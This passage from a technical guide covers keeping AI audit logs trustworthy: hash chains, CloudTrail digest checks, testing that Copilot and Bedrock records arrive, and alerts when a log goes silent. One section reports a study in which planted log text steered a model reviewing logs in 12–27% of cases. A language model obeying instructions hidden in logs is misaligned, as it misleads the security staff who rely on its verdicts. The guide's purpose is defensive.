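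A careful intruder would replace the codes too. Anyone can run the hash function, so the new chain would be consistent. The auditor could detect the change only by comparing the chain's last value, now e6a8, with a saved copy of the original, 5d92. Tarnbrook therefore has to keep the latest value where the intruder can't change it, such as with another company or in append-only storage under a different administrator.

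The saved value also exposes a record missing from the end. If the intruder deletes the third record, the remaining two still form a valid chain, but it ends in b04a, which doesn't match the saved value. Saving the value more often leaves less of the log open to rewriting. If Tarnbrook saves it on the hour, an intruder who arrives at 09:50 can rewrite everything since 09:00 without contradicting any saved value.

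A hash chain can't show that an event was never recorded. If the harness had opened the price list without logging it, the chain would run from the Orrin terms to the email and pass every check. Copilot's records with missing file names would also have passed, as would a record that was false when the software wrote it. Numbering each tool call before it runs helps a little, because a record lost on the way to storage leaves a gap in the numbers, but it doesn't help with an action the harness never detected.

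### A hash chain in daily use

AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes CloudTrail's version of this method. If the customer turns the feature on, CloudTrail hashes every log file it delivers. Every hour it also delivers a digest file, which lists the last hour's log files with their hashes and includes the digital signature of the previous digest. CloudTrail signs each digest with a secret key that the customer doesn't hold. An intruder in Tarnbrook's account could therefore edit a log file but, unlike with the simple chain, could not produce a valid digest to match.

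Turning on the feature produces the digests, but somebody still has to run the check. The command that AWS (2026) documents starts with the newest digest in the chosen period and works backwards. It verifies each signature, recalculates the hashes of the listed log files and reports any file that has changed or disappeared.

The summary can report every log file as valid even when some logs are unverified. In AWS's own example, it reports 63 of 63 log files valid but only 22 of 23 digests. AWS says that it can't vouch for any log file listed in an invalid digest, so the hour that the digest covers remains unverified. The command also ignores any file that no digest lists, so it would not raise an error if someone added a forged log file to the folder. An investigator who relies on a particular file should use the detailed output to confirm that the file is listed.

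CloudTrail stores the digests in a separate folder in the same storage area as the logs. An intruder with full control of that area could delete both. The check would then report a gap but could not recover the contents. Prowler recommends protecting the digests with Object Lock or by requiring a second login code for deletion, and monitoring the check's results.

CloudTrail's digests list only its own log files, so they don't cover the prompts and responses in the Bedrock log. Tarnbrook would have to lock or chain its AI records itself.

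Locked storage can conflict with privacy. If an investigator clears an employee, the firm may want to delete the conversations it copied, but the lock would prevent that until it expired. One solution is to put the hash of each conversation in the chain and keep the text outside the locked storage. The firm can then delete the text and still verify the chain. The program should add random characters to the text before hashing it and delete them along with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a short prompt and confirm the guess by hashing it.

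### Log text that misleads the software reading it

Outsiders write some of the text that ends up in a log, and a language model that reads the log can follow instructions inside that text. The defence is to treat everything in a log as untrusted data, even if the system that stored it is trustworthy.

Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested several forms of this defence on GPT-4o-mini, a small, now dated model. On average, manipulated log text swayed the model 27% of the time with no defence, 17% when the prompt marked each field as untrusted data, and 12% when the researchers also restricted the model to a few fixed answers. Stronger models may do better, but 12% is too high for a firm to rely on prompt wording alone.

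They also recommend that the model cite the fields behind any "harmless" verdict and that a person decide on serious alerts. The model made mistakes more often when writing summaries than when choosing labels, so an analyst should read the original record before closing a serious case. Fixed rules can search the same records alongside the model, and they don't follow instructions.

### Testing whether records arrive

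The most direct way to test a log is to perform a harmless action and search for its record. The planted attacks described earlier test whether a detector raises an alert. Bertram suggests sending a prompt containing a marker nobody else would type and noting the time. The tester then waits, because Microsoft advises allowing at least a day for Copilot data to appear in its reports. Datadog also waited 24 hours before concluding that a record was missing.

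For Tarnbrook, a first round of tests could look like this:

| Known action | Record that should appear | Second source to compare |
|---|---|---|
| A test user asks Copilot to summarise a marked file | Copilot record that names the file | Stored text of the conversation |
| An editor changes the sign-in setting of a test agent | Copilot Studio authentication event | Sign-in log for Copilot Studio |
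| A program sends a marked prompt through Bedrock | Entry in the Bedrock log, with the text | The program's own log |
| An administrator turns off Bedrock logging in a test account | CloudTrail entry and an alert | The time of the last Bedrock entry |

The tester should check whether a record exists and also check each field the firm relies on. A test that only checked whether Copilot had logged something would miss Korman's fault. The text of a prompt can also seem to be missing because the tester lacks permission to read it, or because the test user has no mailbox in Microsoft's cloud. Bertram therefore recommends checking the permission before concluding that the log is at fault.

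Microsoft's published list of Copilot Studio's administrative events can serve as a checklist. A tester could probably work through its 21 entries in an afternoon. Tarnbrook should begin with the events that would hide others, such as changes to logging and sign-in.

One successful test is weak evidence that logging works, because a fault can come and go, as it did in Datadog's later tests. If the software drops a share *q* of events at random, the chance that *n* tests all succeed is (1 − *q*)^*n*. A fault that drops half the events has a 50% chance of going undetected in one test and about a 3% chance in five. If it drops one event in ten, the tester needs 29 repetitions to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Many faults aren't random and appear only with a certain application, file type or kind of request. Five different tests are more likely to catch these than one test repeated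 five times.

### Comparing logs that don't depend on each other

Tests cover only the actions that the tester thinks of, but comparing two logs also covers ordinary traffic. Suppose Tarnbrook's harness logged 900 runs of a purchasing agent in a week, and the model vendor logged 950 runs of the same agent. If matching them by time and run number finds 870 runs in both logs, the harness missed at least 80 runs and the vendor's log missed at least 30.

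The overlap also gives an estimate of how many runs are missing from both logs, using a method ecologists use to count animals. The vendor's log contains 870 of the 900 runs that the harness recorded, or 96.7%. If it also recorded 96.7% of all runs, its 950 runs imply a true total of about 983. The two logs together contain 980 different runs, so about three are in neither.

This estimate assumes that the two logs fail independently. If the harness writes one log and sends the vendor the data for the other, a crash would remove a run from both, and the estimate would be too low. A log from another part of the system, such as the mail server's record of the assistant's sent messages, is a better comparison. An email in that record with no matching tool call means there is a gap somewhere.

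### Alerting on silence

A SIEM should also raise an alert when a log stops arriving. This catches a deleted setting as well as more ordinary causes, such as an expired password on the export job or a vendor moving its interface.

The wait before alerting on a silent log has to suit the source. The main assistant handles about 4,000 interactions an hour, so ten minutes without an entry during the working day almost certainly mean a fault. A small program that calls a model three times an hour on average will make no calls in about 5% of hours (e^−3, if the calls arrive at random), so an hourly check would raise a false alarm about once a day. Waiting for three empty hours in a row cuts the chance of a false alarm at each check to about one in 8,000. Alternatively, a test account can send a marked prompt every hour, and the SIEM can alert whenever the marker doesn't arrive.

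Silence alerts miss partial failures. Microsoft's log kept running while it left out Copilot's file names, and Copilot Studio logged the creation of agents but not changes to their sign-in settings. A firm can track the share of records in which a common field is empty. If 30% of Tarnbrook's Copilot records normally name no file and the share rises to 45% in a week, the firm should find out why. This doesn't work for rare events. A month without a logged change to an agent's sign-in settings may be normal, so only a deliberate test can show whether the log records such changes.

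### Repeating the tests

Datadog confirmed on 15 October 2025 that Microsoft's repair worked, but 29 days later two of the events were missing again. A firm that tested only in October would have missed this. Tarnbrook should therefore repeat its tests after every announced update to a service. It should also test monthly, because cloud vendors don't always tell customers when they change their software, as Copilot's altered behaviour in July 2025 showed.

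When a test fails, the firm should report it to the vendor and record the date of the last successful test. Any search covering the period since then should include a note that the log may be incomplete, so that no one later mistakes an empty result for proof that nothing happened.
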